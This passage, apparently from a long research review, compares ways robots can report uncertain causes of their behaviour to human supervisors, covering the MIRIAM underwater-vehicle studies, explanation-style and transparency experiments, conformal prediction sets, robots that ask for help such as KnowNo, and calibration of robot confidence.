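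A system can present only the candidate explanations that its designers modelled. MIRIAM cannot offer a cause that its expert never mentioned. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues show two reasons for spiralling up, both routine. A supervisor who reads them could conclude that the software has ruled out a jammed fin, when its model may not include one. A long list could make this mistake more likely than a single guess would, because it looks exhaustive.

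Ranking the causes or wording them briefly cannot fix this, because neither adds a missing cause. Updating can also hide the gap, because Bayes' rule depends only on how the listed causes compare with one another. Suppose that, instead of the lookout's report, the supervisor receives evidence that is unlikely under every listed cause, with a 4% chance under transit and 1% under each of the others. The ratio is again four to one, so the update again gives 0.27, 0.68 and 0.05, and transit looks just as well supported as before. But if the list were complete, this evidence would have had only a 2% chance of appearing, compared with 51% for the lookout's report. Such a poor fit suggests that the true cause may not be on the list.

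Designers can make room for that possibility with an entry for "some other cause". If it starts at 5%, and the surprising evidence has a 50% chance of appearing under an unlisted cause, the entry rises to 56% and transit falls to 30%. The weakness is that the 5% and the 50% are both guesses, because nobody can measure how well evidence fits an unnamed cause. In the four experiments on houses, incomes, word puzzles and trauma, the right answer was always among the options, so they don't show how people would react to such an entry.

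Yin and colleagues would let users add their own hypotheses, and the newer AURA system already lets a supervisor ask it to investigate other causes. Both features depend on the supervisor suspecting that the list of explanations is incomplete.

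## Whether supervisors understand a robot better when it gives every reason

A supervisor needs a good mental model of the robot to suspect that a list of causes is incomplete. Three experiments come closest to showing whether fuller explanations build such a model, although none directly compares reporting only what is certain with reporting every candidate cause. They measured understanding in different ways. A 2013 experiment scored what people said about the system. In the 2018 MIRIAM experiment, people rated their own understanding, and a 2023 study of failing robots checked people's answers and their confidence.

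### A music recommender with four kinds of explanation

Kulesza and colleagues recruited 17 people aged 19 to 34, none with a background in computer science. Each person named five artists, then listened to up to eight songs that a prototype recommender chose for them. The recommender first searched about 200,000 users of the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose listening best matched the participant's list, and took 20 artists from those users' listening. Then 100 decision trees, each a series of tests on features such as loudness and tempo, voted on which of those artists' songs the participant would like.

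Participants read the explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had recommended it, and at the end they answered a questionnaire. The researchers scored each person's mental model of the recommender from 0 to 10, based on the number of correct statements minus the number of incorrect ones.

The four versions of the explanations differed in completeness and in soundness, meaning how truthful they were. The soundest described the 100 trees and showed four of them. A less sound version described a single tree that imitated the 100, and the least sound gave one rule about one feature. To make an explanation more complete, the researchers showed more of the similar listeners and added the system's confidence in each song. The most complete versions also had a diagram of the whole process.

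People given the soundest and most complete explanations got three of the four best scores, and the highest score was 8.4. Most people given moderately sound and complete explanations scored near the bottom, although the researchers had expected this version to work best and the fullest one to overwhelm people. Some of the worst scores also came from people given sound but incomplete explanations.

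Explanations that were simplified but complete came second on average. The people who read them were the most positive about whether the benefits justified the effort, but they also gave the three lowest trust ratings. One participant could not see why the explanation kept returning to loudness. The group was right to doubt that the simplified rule was accurate, but wrongly thought the explanations left a lot out.

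These results are suggestive at best, because each group had only four or five people and the researchers ran no significance tests. The study also used a system whose reasons were known, so a more complete explanation covered more of one real process. A more complete answer about why a vehicle is spiralling adds reasons that may be false. The study therefore supports telling people more about how a system works, but it offers little evidence on whether to tell them guesses about the reasons for its behaviour.

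The confidence figure was the only information about uncertainty, and participants mostly ignored it. Of the 13 people who saw it, across three of the four groups, only two mentioned it, once each. A poor song choice does a listener almost no harm, so a supervisor with a vehicle at risk might take more notice of the figure.

People also invented reasons when the explanation was complete. All 17 participants had a full list of the features the recommender could use, but each of them at some point assumed it had information that it did not, such as the singer's tone of voice.

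### The MIRIAM experiment with underwater-vehicle experts

In November 2018, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues tested a similar question with 21 people who worked on software for AUVs, including operators and engineers. Each watched three videos of a mission on the SeeTrack map, with a chat beside it in which a supervisor questioned MIRIAM. Everyone saw the same mission, but MIRIAM's replies differed between three groups of seven. One group saw several detailed reasons, another saw one detailed reason, and the third saw several brief reasons.

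After each video, participants rated how much they agreed with several statements, on a scale from 1 to 7. Four were about satisfaction, such as whether the explanations were useful and easy to understand, and one was about whether they would be worth reading. Two more were about whether the explanations increased the participant's understanding of how AUVs work and of what the vehicles were doing. The researchers averaged these two ratings into a general mental-model score. A longer questionnaire at the end measured trust.

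| Average score | Several detailed reasons | One detailed reason | Several brief reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot (of 100) | 76.7 | 68.4 | 72.0 |
| Satisfaction (of 7) | 5.56 | 5.51 | 6.06 |
| "Worth it" (of 7) | 5.76 | 5.62 | 6.24 |
| Understanding how AUVs work (of 7) | 5.05 | 4.81 | 5.57 |
| Understanding what they were doing (of 7) | 5.57 | 5.19 | 6.14 |
| General mental model (of 7) | 5.31 | 5.00 | 5.86 |

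The version that gave several reasons briefly scored highest on everything except trust. Only the differences in the three rows on understanding were statistically significant, so the trust scores do not show that the experts trusted any version more than another. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggested that these experts already knew the details, which may have made the longer wording redundant or even frustrating.

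The second video shows most clearly the problem with giving only one reason. The supervisor again asks twice why the vehicle is spiralling up, but this time the most likely reason changes between the two answers. People who were shown a list had already read the new reason in the first answer, while those shown only one reason saw MIRIAM replace it with another. The researchers thought this change hurt the single-reason group's understanding of what the vehicle was doing, and might also explain their lower trust.

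MIRIAM reported its best estimate both times, so the reversal shows a weakness of giving the best guess early rather than a malfunction. A system that reported only what was certain would have avoided the reversal by waiting, but the experiment did not include one.

### How much the MIRIAM scores can support

Chiyah Garcia and colleagues concluded that giving all the reasons was the factor that consistently helped people understand, but their comparisons provide stronger evidence for brevity. The two groups with detailed wording differed only in the number of reasons. Their general scores were 5.31 and 5.00, a difference that narrowly missed the study's threshold for significance (p = 0.02, when it had to be below 0.0167). The two groups with several reasons differed only in wording, and the brief version was significantly better. No group saw a single brief reason, which might have done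 as well as the brief list.

The significance test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether some groups rank higher than others, also has a problem. If each of the 21 people counts once and no scores are tied, the test statistic cannot exceed 17.82. It reaches that value only when the groups do not overlap, meaning that everyone in the top group outscores everyone in the middle group, who all outscore everyone in the bottom group. The researchers reported 17.85 for the general score. Ties can raise the limit a little, but the averages and spreads in the paper mean that the groups must have overlapped considerably.

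The calculation therefore almost certainly treated each person's ratings of the three videos as if they came from different people. Someone who likes one explanation will probably like the next, so three ratings from one person carry less information than single ratings from three people. In the extreme case, where each person rated every video alike, the standard error would be about 0.59 for the 0.55-point gap between the brief and detailed lists, and about 0.67 for the 0.86-point gap between the brief list and the single reason. Neither gap would be significant. If each person's ratings were unrelated, the standard errors would be 0.34 and 0.39. The true standard errors lie between these extremes, so the evidence is weaker than the published p-values imply.

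One result favours giving a single reason. The group given one reason rated their understanding of how AUVs work more highly over the three videos, and their final rating was the highest of any group. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues suggested that one reason might be appropriate when a mission is less urgent, since people can build up their understanding over time. That may be right, but everyone watched the videos in the same order, and the last video differed from the others in that the supervisor asks why the vehicle is not visiting a target and the answer explains the rules it follows. The rise could reflect that question rather than gradual learning.

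The most basic limitation is that participants judged their own understanding. They were not asked to work out what the vehicle was doing or predict what it would do next. Before seeing any explanation, they already rated their knowledge of how AUVs work at 6.2 out of 7 on average.

### Explanations of failing inspection robots

*Explanation Styles for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems* (Robb, Liu and Hastie, 2023) reports a study of how a robot's explanations changed people's accuracy about what had happened and their confidence in their answers. The study analysed 238 sets of responses from members of the public, who watched videos of a simulated inspection robot moving around a gas station. Two practice videos showed successful missions and five showed failures, such as a low battery. After each video, participants chose what had happened from a list and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.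 They then read the robot's explanation and answered again.

Each participant saw one of five styles of explanation. The table shows what each style contained when the battery was low and how it affected people compared with a control explanation that only restated the robot's goal.

| Explanation | Content in the low-battery example | Correct answers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | It could not follow its planned path | No significant change | No significant change |
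| Action and history | It set out, slowed to a stop and could not continue | No significant change | Higher |
| Action and context | It could not find a path because hard work had left it low on power | Higher | Higher |
| Action, history and context | It set out, then slowed to a stop because it was low on power | Higher | Higher |

The explanation with history but no context made people more confident but no more accurate. If anything, they were slightly worse at identifying the fault after reading it. It recounted events they had mostly just seen and gave no cause, but it may have sounded like an account of what went wrong. Robb and colleagues warned that such misplaced confidence could have serious consequences in real operations. Trust was highest with the explanation that contained everything, and significantly higher than with the control or the action alone.

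The gain from context probably overstates how much it helped people understand the robot, because the explanations with context more or less named the fault that participants had to pick from the list. These explanations also presented a single cause as fact, so the study does not show how people handle several uncertain causes. The participants were not experts, and the researchers noted that professional operators might find the longest version too wordy.

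Even so, the study is a good reason to be cautious about the MIRIAM ratings. If Robb and colleagues had asked only how sure people were, they would have concluded that history alone improved understanding. Confidence in an answer and a rating of how much an explanation helped both depend on people judging their own understanding, though they are not quite the same.

### Feeling informed and being informed

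*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) summarises work by Rozenblit and Keil on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they know how a bicycle or a zip works until someone asks them to explain it in detail. It also cites Chromik and colleagues, who found that people felt they understood an AI model after reading explanations of it but predicted its decisions poorly in new cases.

False explanations can produce the same feeling of understanding. *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), a study of explainer videos, cites earlier research in which people reported a high level of understanding after seeing common misconceptions presented as correct science. A supervisor could therefore find a wrong reason for a spiral just as enlightening as the right one, and researchers could not detect the difference from a satisfaction questionnaire.

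Some newer studies have tested understanding with questions that have a right answer. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained software agents to play the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* with four goals, such as eating dots or losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people a moment from a game with an explanation of the agent's behaviour and asked which goal the agent was pursuing, a question that guessing would get right 25% of the time. Participants also rated how well each kind of explanation helped them understand the goal.

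| Kind of explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Image highlighting what influenced its next action | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With the sentence about the next action, people did little better than guessing, but they rated it almost as highly as the video. They rated the reward forecast lowest, but it gave the second-best accuracy, largely because one of the four goals was easy to recognise from its negative rewards. Confidence was a reasonable guide to accuracy with the video, where 31% of "unconfident" answers and 60% of "very confident" ones were right. With the sentence, only 21% of "very confident" answers were right.

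Towers and colleagues concluded that self-ratings can't show whether an explanation works. Their survey had no attention checks after the opening questions, and some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, which probably lowered accuracy. But confusion doesn't explain why participants thought they understood the short sentence so well.

People's preferences can also be a misleading guide to how well they understand a robot. *HiBRIDGE* (2026) describes a robot that decides whom to address in a group and what kind of remark to make. Twenty people compared an explanation of each step of its decision with an explanation of only the final choice. In 80 comparisons, they preferred the stepwise explanation 45 times and the other 23 times. But neither explanation made them significantly more accurate at predicting what the robot would do next than having no explanation. The sample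 was small, and the robot could often plausibly have made any of several remarks, so the test may have missed a modest benefit.

People's sense of how well they understand a robot sometimes matches how well they actually understand it. *What Does a Meow Mean?* (2026) tested a companion robot that communicates without words. When the researchers removed its display, older participants interpreted the robot less accurately and reported that it was harder to understand. They accepted it almost as readily, so measuring only how much they liked it would not have revealed most of the problem. Their sense of understanding may have matched their accuracy because people notice when a signal is missing, whereas a fluent explanation gives them no obvious sign that they have misunderstood.

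Many studies of robot explanations still depend on participants' ratings. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), participants reported that visual feedback helped them more than sound, and the paper infers from this that they understood better. In *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026), people rated richer explanations as more complete and more useful, but those ratings do not measure whether people could predict the robot's path.

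People do not always rate the fuller explanation higher either. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) analysed responses from 104 people who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Some saw a full explanation of each action, some saw a shorter one giving only the reason the system chose that action over an alternative, and some saw none. People trusted the system more with the short version than with the full one. In two of the six scenarios, people with the full version were less sure that the system had acted correctly than people with no explanation. Winikoff suspected that long or complex explanations can reduce confidence. His full explanations listed all the factors behind one known choice, so they are more like the music recommender's explanations than like a list of possible causes.

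### Choosing what to tell, and testing whether it helped

Which statements a robot makes may matter more to a supervisor's understanding than how many it makes. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) reports a test in which 10 people tried to guess a warehouse robot's goal from three options. The robot described its plan one action at a time, starting with the first action, the last action, or the action that best distinguished its real goal from the others a person might suspect.

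With the last method, people guessed correctly 85% of the time after hearing roughly a fifth of the plan, or about two statements. To do as well, they needed about half the plan when the robot started describing it from the end, and nearly all of it when the robot started from the beginning. The test was very small and the robot was certain of its own plan, but the principle could apply to a spiralling vehicle. A statement such as "it will stop at 5 metres if it is moving to its safe depth, and surface if it needs a GPS fix" would let the supervisor tell the two reasons apart, which a bare list does not.

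Asking people to make predictions may itself help them learn. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught people how two simulated robots behave, including a taxi that delivers packages and avoids mud. Some participants saw incorrect demonstrations and had to correct them. Narayan found that correcting the demonstrations and explaining their reasoning helped people remember the robots' behaviour over time. Supervisors could practise this way before a mission, whichever reporting policy the software follows.

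A fair test of reporting policies would also have to give supervisors credit for being unsure when they should be. Suppose a GPS fix and a transit to safe depth are equally likely reasons for a robot's behaviour. A supervisor who hears only "GPS fix" and believes it will be right half the time. A supervisor who hears both reasons and has to pick one will also be right half the time, so a multiple-choice test would show no benefit from hearing both.

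The difference appears if supervisors give a probability and are scored on its squared distance from the truth, with the GPS fix counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. The supervisor who is certain of the fix has an error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, for an average of 0.5. The supervisor who gives it a 50% chance always has an error of 0.25. With this scoring, supervisors would do better for knowing that the cause is still uncertain, which they could not do with the MIRIAM ratings or the multiple-choice answers about failing robots.

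## Whether people decide better from several options than from one

A supervisor who knows that the cause is uncertain still has to choose what to do. The choice is harder for someone in charge of several unmanned vehicles, who must decide where to send each one while new reports keep arriving. In the 2010s, the US Army Research Laboratory studied this problem in a project called IMPACT, where a software agent proposed plans for a mixed team of vehicles and a person chose between them.

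### Plan A or plan B

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people use a computer interface to direct unmanned vehicles on missions. For each mission, the agent recommended plan A and offered plan B as an alternative. Plan B was better in three missions out of eight, because of information the agent had not used, such as the commander's intent or an intelligence report. Each person did eight missions with each of three displays, so someone who always chose plan A would have been right in 15 of 24. To do better, people had to notice when the information the agent had not used counted against plan A.

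The displays followed a model from *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), which sorts what an interface can show about an agent into three levels. The table illustrates these levels with an invented plan.

| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's current state, goals and proposed actions | Send the boat to the north gate by this route |
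| 2 | The reasoning behind the actions and the constraints on them | The drone is nearer, but only the boat carries the right sensor |
| 3 | Predicted results, the chance of success, and how uncertain these are | The boat should arrive in 10 minutes, or 15 if the sea is rough |

Much of this can be shown graphically. For example, a map could use larger icons for vehicles that would arrive sooner and fainter ones for vehicles that lack the right equipment, so a supervisor sees at a glance why the agent passed over the nearest one. Chen and colleagues suggested that a supervisor who is short of time may not need all three levels, only the proposed action and its likely result.

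As the displays showed more about each plan, people performed better, trusted the agent more and found it more usable. At least with two plans, the extra information did not increase their workload or response times, although Mercado and colleagues noted that earlier research had found such increases.

The third level combines predicted results with the uncertainty about them, so a benefit at that level could come from either. Later work looked at uncertainty separately, with less encouraging results. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, reported that transparency improved performance, usability and trust, but that showing uncertainty might reduce usability and trust. Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness*, found that adding uncertainty to the interface did not increase trust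 further, though greater transparency did not necessarily increase workload.

Studies of other military agents also found limits to the benefits of showing more information. In *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015), 45 college students monitored a simulated ground robot that travels with soldiers. Those who saw predictions and uncertainty as well as the robot's status and reasoning did not understand the situation significantly better. Trust rose during the session only in the group that saw just status and reasoning. *Agent Reasoning Transparency's Effect on Operator Workload* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that adding ambiguous information to the most transparent display made people work harder and behave more complacently.

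The complacency is worrying. The trust results are less worrying, because the 2014 model did not predict that trust would always rise with transparency, and an agent whose top recommendation is wrong in three missions out of eight deserves some distrust.

These experiments also don't show whether people decide better from several options than from one, because both plans were always on the screen. They test what to tell people about the options. Testing whether to show more than one would require a group that saw only plan A. People in that group could still reject plan A when it clashed with the commander's intent, but they would have to think of an alternative themselves.

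### A list that grows with the doubt

Always showing two options is a crude rule, because the second adds little when the first is almost certainly right, and two may be too few when the software is very unsure. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that lets the number of options vary. It turns a model's probabilities into a prediction set, a list of options that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. For example, designers might want the list to include the true reason for a vehicle's behaviour 90% of the time. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the common version, split conformal prediction.

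1. They collect 99 past cases for which they know the true reason and which they did not use to train the model.
2. For each case, they take the probability that the model gave to the true reason and subtract it from 1 to get a score. A true reason with a probability of 0.80 scores 0.20, and one with a probability of 0.25 scores 0.75, so high scores mark the cases that the model handled badly.
3. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cut-off. The position comes from adding one to the number of cases and multiplying by the target (100 × 0.9). Suppose this score is 0.70.
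4. In each new case, the software lists every reason that scores 0.70 or less, which means every reason with a probability of at least 0.30.

For the spiralling vehicle with probabilities of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10, the list would contain the GPS fix and the transit to safe depth but not the fault.

The method works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the true reason passes the cut-off. This holds even if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated, but a poor model makes the cut-off more lenient and the lists longer.

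| Probabilities of three reasons | Number listed |
|---|---|
| 0.92, 0.05, 0.03 | One |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Two |
| 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | Three |
| 0.42, 0.29, 0.29 | One |

The list usually shrinks to one reason when the model is sure, so this method falls between reporting only what is certain and reporting every candidate. But the list can also shrink to one reason when the model is unsure. With probabilities of 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, the list contains only the first reason, even though it is more likely to be wrong than right. Other versions of the method reduce this problem by adding up the probabilities, starting with the most likely reason, so that the list is more reliably longer when the model is unsure.

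The 90% is also an average over many cases, and Hullman and colleagues note that people sometimes mistake it for the chance that a particular list is right. Of 100 lists, 60 might have one reason and 40 have several. If 58 of the short lists and 32 of the long ones contained the true reason, the method would have met its target, but only 80% of the long lists would have been right, and those are the cases where supervisors need the most help.

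For an underwater vehicle, the first step may be the hardest, because someone has to establish the true reason for 99 surprising manoeuvres under conditions like those of future missions. A simulator could supply the cases cheaply, but the sea-loch test of MIRIAM showed how much communication can differ between a simulator and the water. With only 99 cases, the highest useful target is 99%, because a stricter one would force the software to list every option.

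### Two trials that seem to disagree

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested prediction sets on 450 people, who each did one of three tasks. The tasks were naming an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, picking the emotion in a Reddit comment, and deciding what kind of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence referred to. Each task had 10 or 20 possible answers. In each task, 50 people had no help, 50 saw the model's top three answers and 50 saw a prediction set. The sets contained the right answer about as often as the lists of three but were shorter, averaging between 1.7 and 2.5 options. Neither display showed probabilities.

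People were more accurate with the sets than with the lists of three in every task, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. In the emotion task, for example, accuracy was 59.1% with the sets and 55.4% with the lists. The sets helped most when they contained a single option, and made people clearly faster only in the task about names.

This is good evidence that a list of varying length is better than one of fixed length, but no group saw only the model's best answer. Someone who always accepted that answer would have been right for 67.2% of the emotions and 91.1% of the names, which is better than people did on average in either task, whatever help they had.

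Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) included the missing comparison in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*. They divided 600 people into four groups, who saw no predictions, the model's top answer, its top ten answers, or a prediction set. The top answer and the top ten came with probabilities, while the prediction set was ordered by likelihood but had no numbers. Each person labelled 16 images, choosing from 1,000 possible labels. The researchers had distorted twelve of the images with effects such as blur, snow and frost, which made them unlike the images the model had learned from.

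Overall accuracy was 41% without help, 63% with one answer, 64% with ten and 66% with the set. The three averages with help are similar, but the results differed greatly between kinds of image. The table shows how often each display contained the right answer, and how often people then chose it.

| Images | Right answer on display (one / ten / set) | People's accuracy (one / ten / set) |
|---|---|---|
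| Ordinary, hard, with sets averaging 8 options | 40% / 100% / 90% | 55.6% / 64.5% / 74.2% |
| Distorted, easy | 100% / 100% / 100% | 89.6% / 85.7% / 79.5% |
| Distorted, hard, with sets averaging 30 options | 0% / 60% / 90% | 16.9% / 36.3% / 45.1% |
| Distorted, hard, with sets averaging 91 options | 10% / 20% / 90% | 40.9% / 30.1% / 51.1% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that sets reduced accuracy on ordinary images and improved it on unfamiliar ones. The detailed results suggest that familiarity mattered less than whether the shorter displays contained the right answer. On the easy distorted images, every display contained it, and people did best with the fewest options. On the hard distorted images, the top ten often left it out, and the long sets helped despite their length. Fairly short sets also did well on hard ordinary images, though the margins of error overlapped. Accuracy on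 such images fell to 52.8% when the sets averaged about 51 options.

Showing people the right answer was often not enough for them to choose it. When people who saw sets got an ordinary image wrong, the set had included the right label 60% of the time. For people who saw the top ten labels, the figure was 80%.

The results for people without help give some support to reporting only what is certain. On the hard distorted images whose sets held about 30 options, people scored 23.6% unaided and nearly twice that with the sets. But on those whose sets held about 91 options, unaided people scored 52.2%, slightly more than people given sets and much more than people given one answer or ten. Zhang and colleagues suggested that withholding predictions might be best in such cases.

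The study also gives mixed evidence for Miller's worry that people fixate on a single recommendation. People who saw one answer were the most likely to search for a better label, perhaps because a single wrong answer is easy to dismiss. On the images with the longest sets, they did better than people who saw ten answers. But on images with sets of about 30 options, the single answer was always wrong, and people who saw it were less accurate than people who had no help.

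The two trials disagree less than they first appear to, since both fit the view that extra options help when the top answer is often wrong and the list is short enough to check. Cresswell and colleagues compared sets with a list that was just as likely to contain the right answer, so the sets had the advantage of being shorter. Zhang and colleagues used sets that were often several times longer than the list of ten and lacked the probabilities that the list had. They also chose images so that half had sets that were long for the image's difficulty. In the full pool of ordinary images, 56% had sets of no more than one option, so sets would probably have done better on a typical sample.

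A vehicle's software usually has only a few reasons to choose from, so the lists it gives a supervisor would be short, like those that helped in the trial by Cresswell and colleagues. But supervisors tend to ask why when something unusual happens, and unusual cases resemble the distorted images. The statistical guarantee does not cover such cases. The sets for distorted images still contained the right label about 80% of the time, against a target of 95%, but they had to be very long to do so, and a list drawn from three or four reasons cannot grow in that way.

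### Choosing an action from a prediction set

If supervisors have accurate probabilities and know how bad each mistake would be, their best choice is the action with the lowest expected loss. Hullman and colleagues point out that a prediction set provides no such rule, because it does not indicate which of its options are more likely. They conclude that the best use of a set is undefined for anyone who only wants to keep the average loss down.

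People given a list of options might form their own view first and check whether it is on the list, or they might look at the list first and consider nothing else. Some participants in the image-labelling trial reported each of these approaches. People might also treat everything on the list as equally likely. These approaches can lead to different decisions from the same list, so an experiment on one group of users may not predict how another will perform.

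Hullman and colleagues describe how Kiyani and colleagues showed what people should do if they want protection against the worst outcome. They should find the greatest loss that each action could lead to under any of the listed options, then take the action for which this loss is smallest. This could be sensible in medicine, where a missed disease may be fatal.

Even this rule depends heavily on where the list stops. Suppose that aborting the vehicle's mission costs £20,000 whatever the cause, while carrying on costs nothing if the manoeuvre is routine and £500,000 if there is a fault. If the chance of a fault is 10%, carrying on has an expected cost of £50,000, so the supervisor should abort. But the prediction set omits the fault, and carrying on costs nothing under either of the listed reasons, so a supervisor following the worst-case rule would carry on. A longer list could cause the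 opposite error. If it included a fault with a probability of 1%, a supervisor following the rule would abort, although carrying on would have an expected cost of only £5,000.

Both errors occur because every omission counts equally against the 90% target, whether the list leaves out a GPS fix or a fault. Hullman and colleagues mention recent methods that consider the consequences of decisions when constructing the sets, but someone must specify beforehand how bad each consequence would be. A simpler remedy is to print each option's probability beside it.

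According to Hullman and colleagues, Straitouri and Rodriguez found that people labelled images more accurately when they could choose only from the prediction set. The same restriction could be dangerous when a supervisor knows something that the set doesn't reflect, such as that the crew has just replaced a fin. Hullman and colleagues suggest letting experts query a set about the outcomes that matter most to them, which would suit a chat interface like MIRIAM's.

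### Robots that ask which option is right

Designers can also use prediction sets to decide when a robot should consult a person. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a system called KnowNo that does this. In the paper's example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter. A language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here". The language model gives each choice a probability, and the software keeps those that pass a conformal cut-off. If one choice remains, the robot acts on it. If several remain, it shows them to a person and asks which is right.

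Tasks with several steps need a further adjustment because each step changes what the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues scored each example task by the step where the model gave the right action the lowest probability. They then applied the resulting cut-off to every step, so that the target covers the whole task. They used 400 examples and a slightly stricter cut-off than the basic method requires, to be 99% sure of reaching the target.

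In one test, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which it had read beforehand. The target was a 75% success rate. KnowNo completed 74% of 50 trials, while a robot that never asked for help completed 38%. KnowNo asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. A simpler method, which added options until their uncalibrated probabilities reached a set total, had about the same success rate but asked for help at 72% of steps.

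In a second test, in an office kitchen, the robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, above the target of 85%, but completed the task only 76% of the time. The guarantee covers only the choice of action and assumes that the robot can carry it out. When the researchers ran the same planning test with a weaker language model, GPT-3.5, the system still met the target but asked for help in 86% of cases instead of 67%.

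When only one option passes, KnowNo does something like certain-only reporting, and when several pass, it lists them. Its results show that robots do better when they can ask. They don't show that people choose well from a list, because Ren and colleagues assumed that the person would always answer correctly. This assumption is reasonable for the bowls, since the person knows which one they meant, but a supervisor who reads two reasons for a spiral may not know which is true.

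Several later systems build on KnowNo. *CoFineLLM* (2025) keeps its procedure and fine-tunes the language model to work with it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, lists other approaches, including one that distinguishes ambiguous instructions from difficult tasks and one that checks plans against explicit assumptions.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) addresses KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out whatever action it chooses. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts where each would lead and describes the results in words. The choices always include "none of the above". A model that handles both images and text compares the descriptions with the instruction, and a conformal cut-off determines which choices remain. If one movement remains, the robot carries it out, and if several choices remain, it asks what the person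 meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to take the controls and learns from the correction.

When the model reasoned step by step before giving its probabilities, the robot asked for clarification almost every time despite the cut-off, too often for the questions to be useful. Yuan and colleagues got better results by having the model first list what the person might have meant and how likely each meaning was. In tests with 20 ambiguous instructions, asking questions raised the success rate by a further 15% over a similar system that did not calibrate its choices.

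The robot also needed less physical help. When it had to put a cup in a bin, people intervened for 6% of the steps, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in and 16% when the robot asked for help whenever several versions of its controller disagreed. But Yuan and colleagues counted each question as a single step of intervention, reasoning that answering is easier than steering. For a supervisor watching several vehicles, a question could be a considerably greater burden than one step of intervention.

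## Whether a robot's stated confidence can be relied on

Certain-only reporting uses the software's confidence to decide which explanations to withhold, and all-candidates reporting uses it to put them in order. Wrong confidence figures can therefore make certain-only reporting withhold the wrong explanations and all-candidates reporting list them in the wrong order.

### How bad calibration affects each policy

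Suppose the software estimates a 90% chance that the spiralling vehicle is heading for a GPS fix, 7% that it is moving to its safe depth and 3% that it has a fault, but the true figures for such cases are 55%, 35% and 10%. With a threshold of 80%, a certain-only system reports the GPS fix with no sign of doubt on the supervisor's screen, and is wrong 45% of the time.

A list of all the candidates still contains the right reason, but the supervisor may give it too little weight. In the earlier example, inaccurate starting figures would leave the GPS fix at 74% and the transit at 23% after the lookout's report, when the transit should be ahead.

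Software can also understate its confidence. If it reports 55%, 35% and 10% when the true figures are 90%, 7% and 3%, the filter withholds an explanation that is right nine times in ten. The list puts that explanation first but gives the risk of a fault as 10% instead of 3%. At the earlier costs of £20,000 for aborting and £500,000 for carrying on with a fault, this would lead a supervisor to abort, although carrying on would cost £15,000 on average.

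In both examples the list is still in the right order. The order goes wrong when the software is overconfident about some reasons and underconfident about others. For instance, software tuned on routine missions might underestimate the probability of a fault and put it at the bottom of the list, where a hurried supervisor may not read it. Zollo and Zemel similarly found that models controlling robot arms were overconfident about some dimensions of movement and underconfident about others.

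Both policies also need confidence to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which good calibration alone does not guarantee. A system that is right 76% of the time could report 76% confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that figure to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A filter set at 80% would block every answer, and one set at 70% would let every answer through, including the errors.

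### Simulated failures with known causes

Checking a robot's confidence in its explanations of failures requires knowing the true explanations, which are often uncertain for real failures. Pathak and Krishna (2026) avoided this problem in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* by deliberately causing failures in simulation. They simulated a robot arm that moves objects around a table and generated 2,200 failures of each of three types. They then trained simple classifiers to identify the cause from either camera images or force data from the wrist and gripper.

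| Type of failure | Possible causes | Accuracy from images | Accuracy from force data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp (the object slips during a lift) | Weak grip, heavy object, slippery surface | 55% at best | 99% |
| Detection (the robot cannot find the object) | Object hidden, missing or under an unfamiliar name; dim light | 91% | Not reported |
| Placement (the robot cannot put the object down) | Container closed, full or out of reach | 99.8%, but 61% from new camera angles | Not reported |

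The high score for placement was misleading. One of the causes moved the container, so the classifier had learned where the container appeared in the picture, and its accuracy fell sharply when the camera moved. Pathak and Krishna rejected that score. The other two high scores passed the same kind of check.

They then tested six open vision-language models, which take both images and text, from the Qwen, Cosmos, InternVL, Pixtral and Llama families. Each model received eight images from a failed attempt, chose a cause from a list that also offered "cannot be determined", and rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

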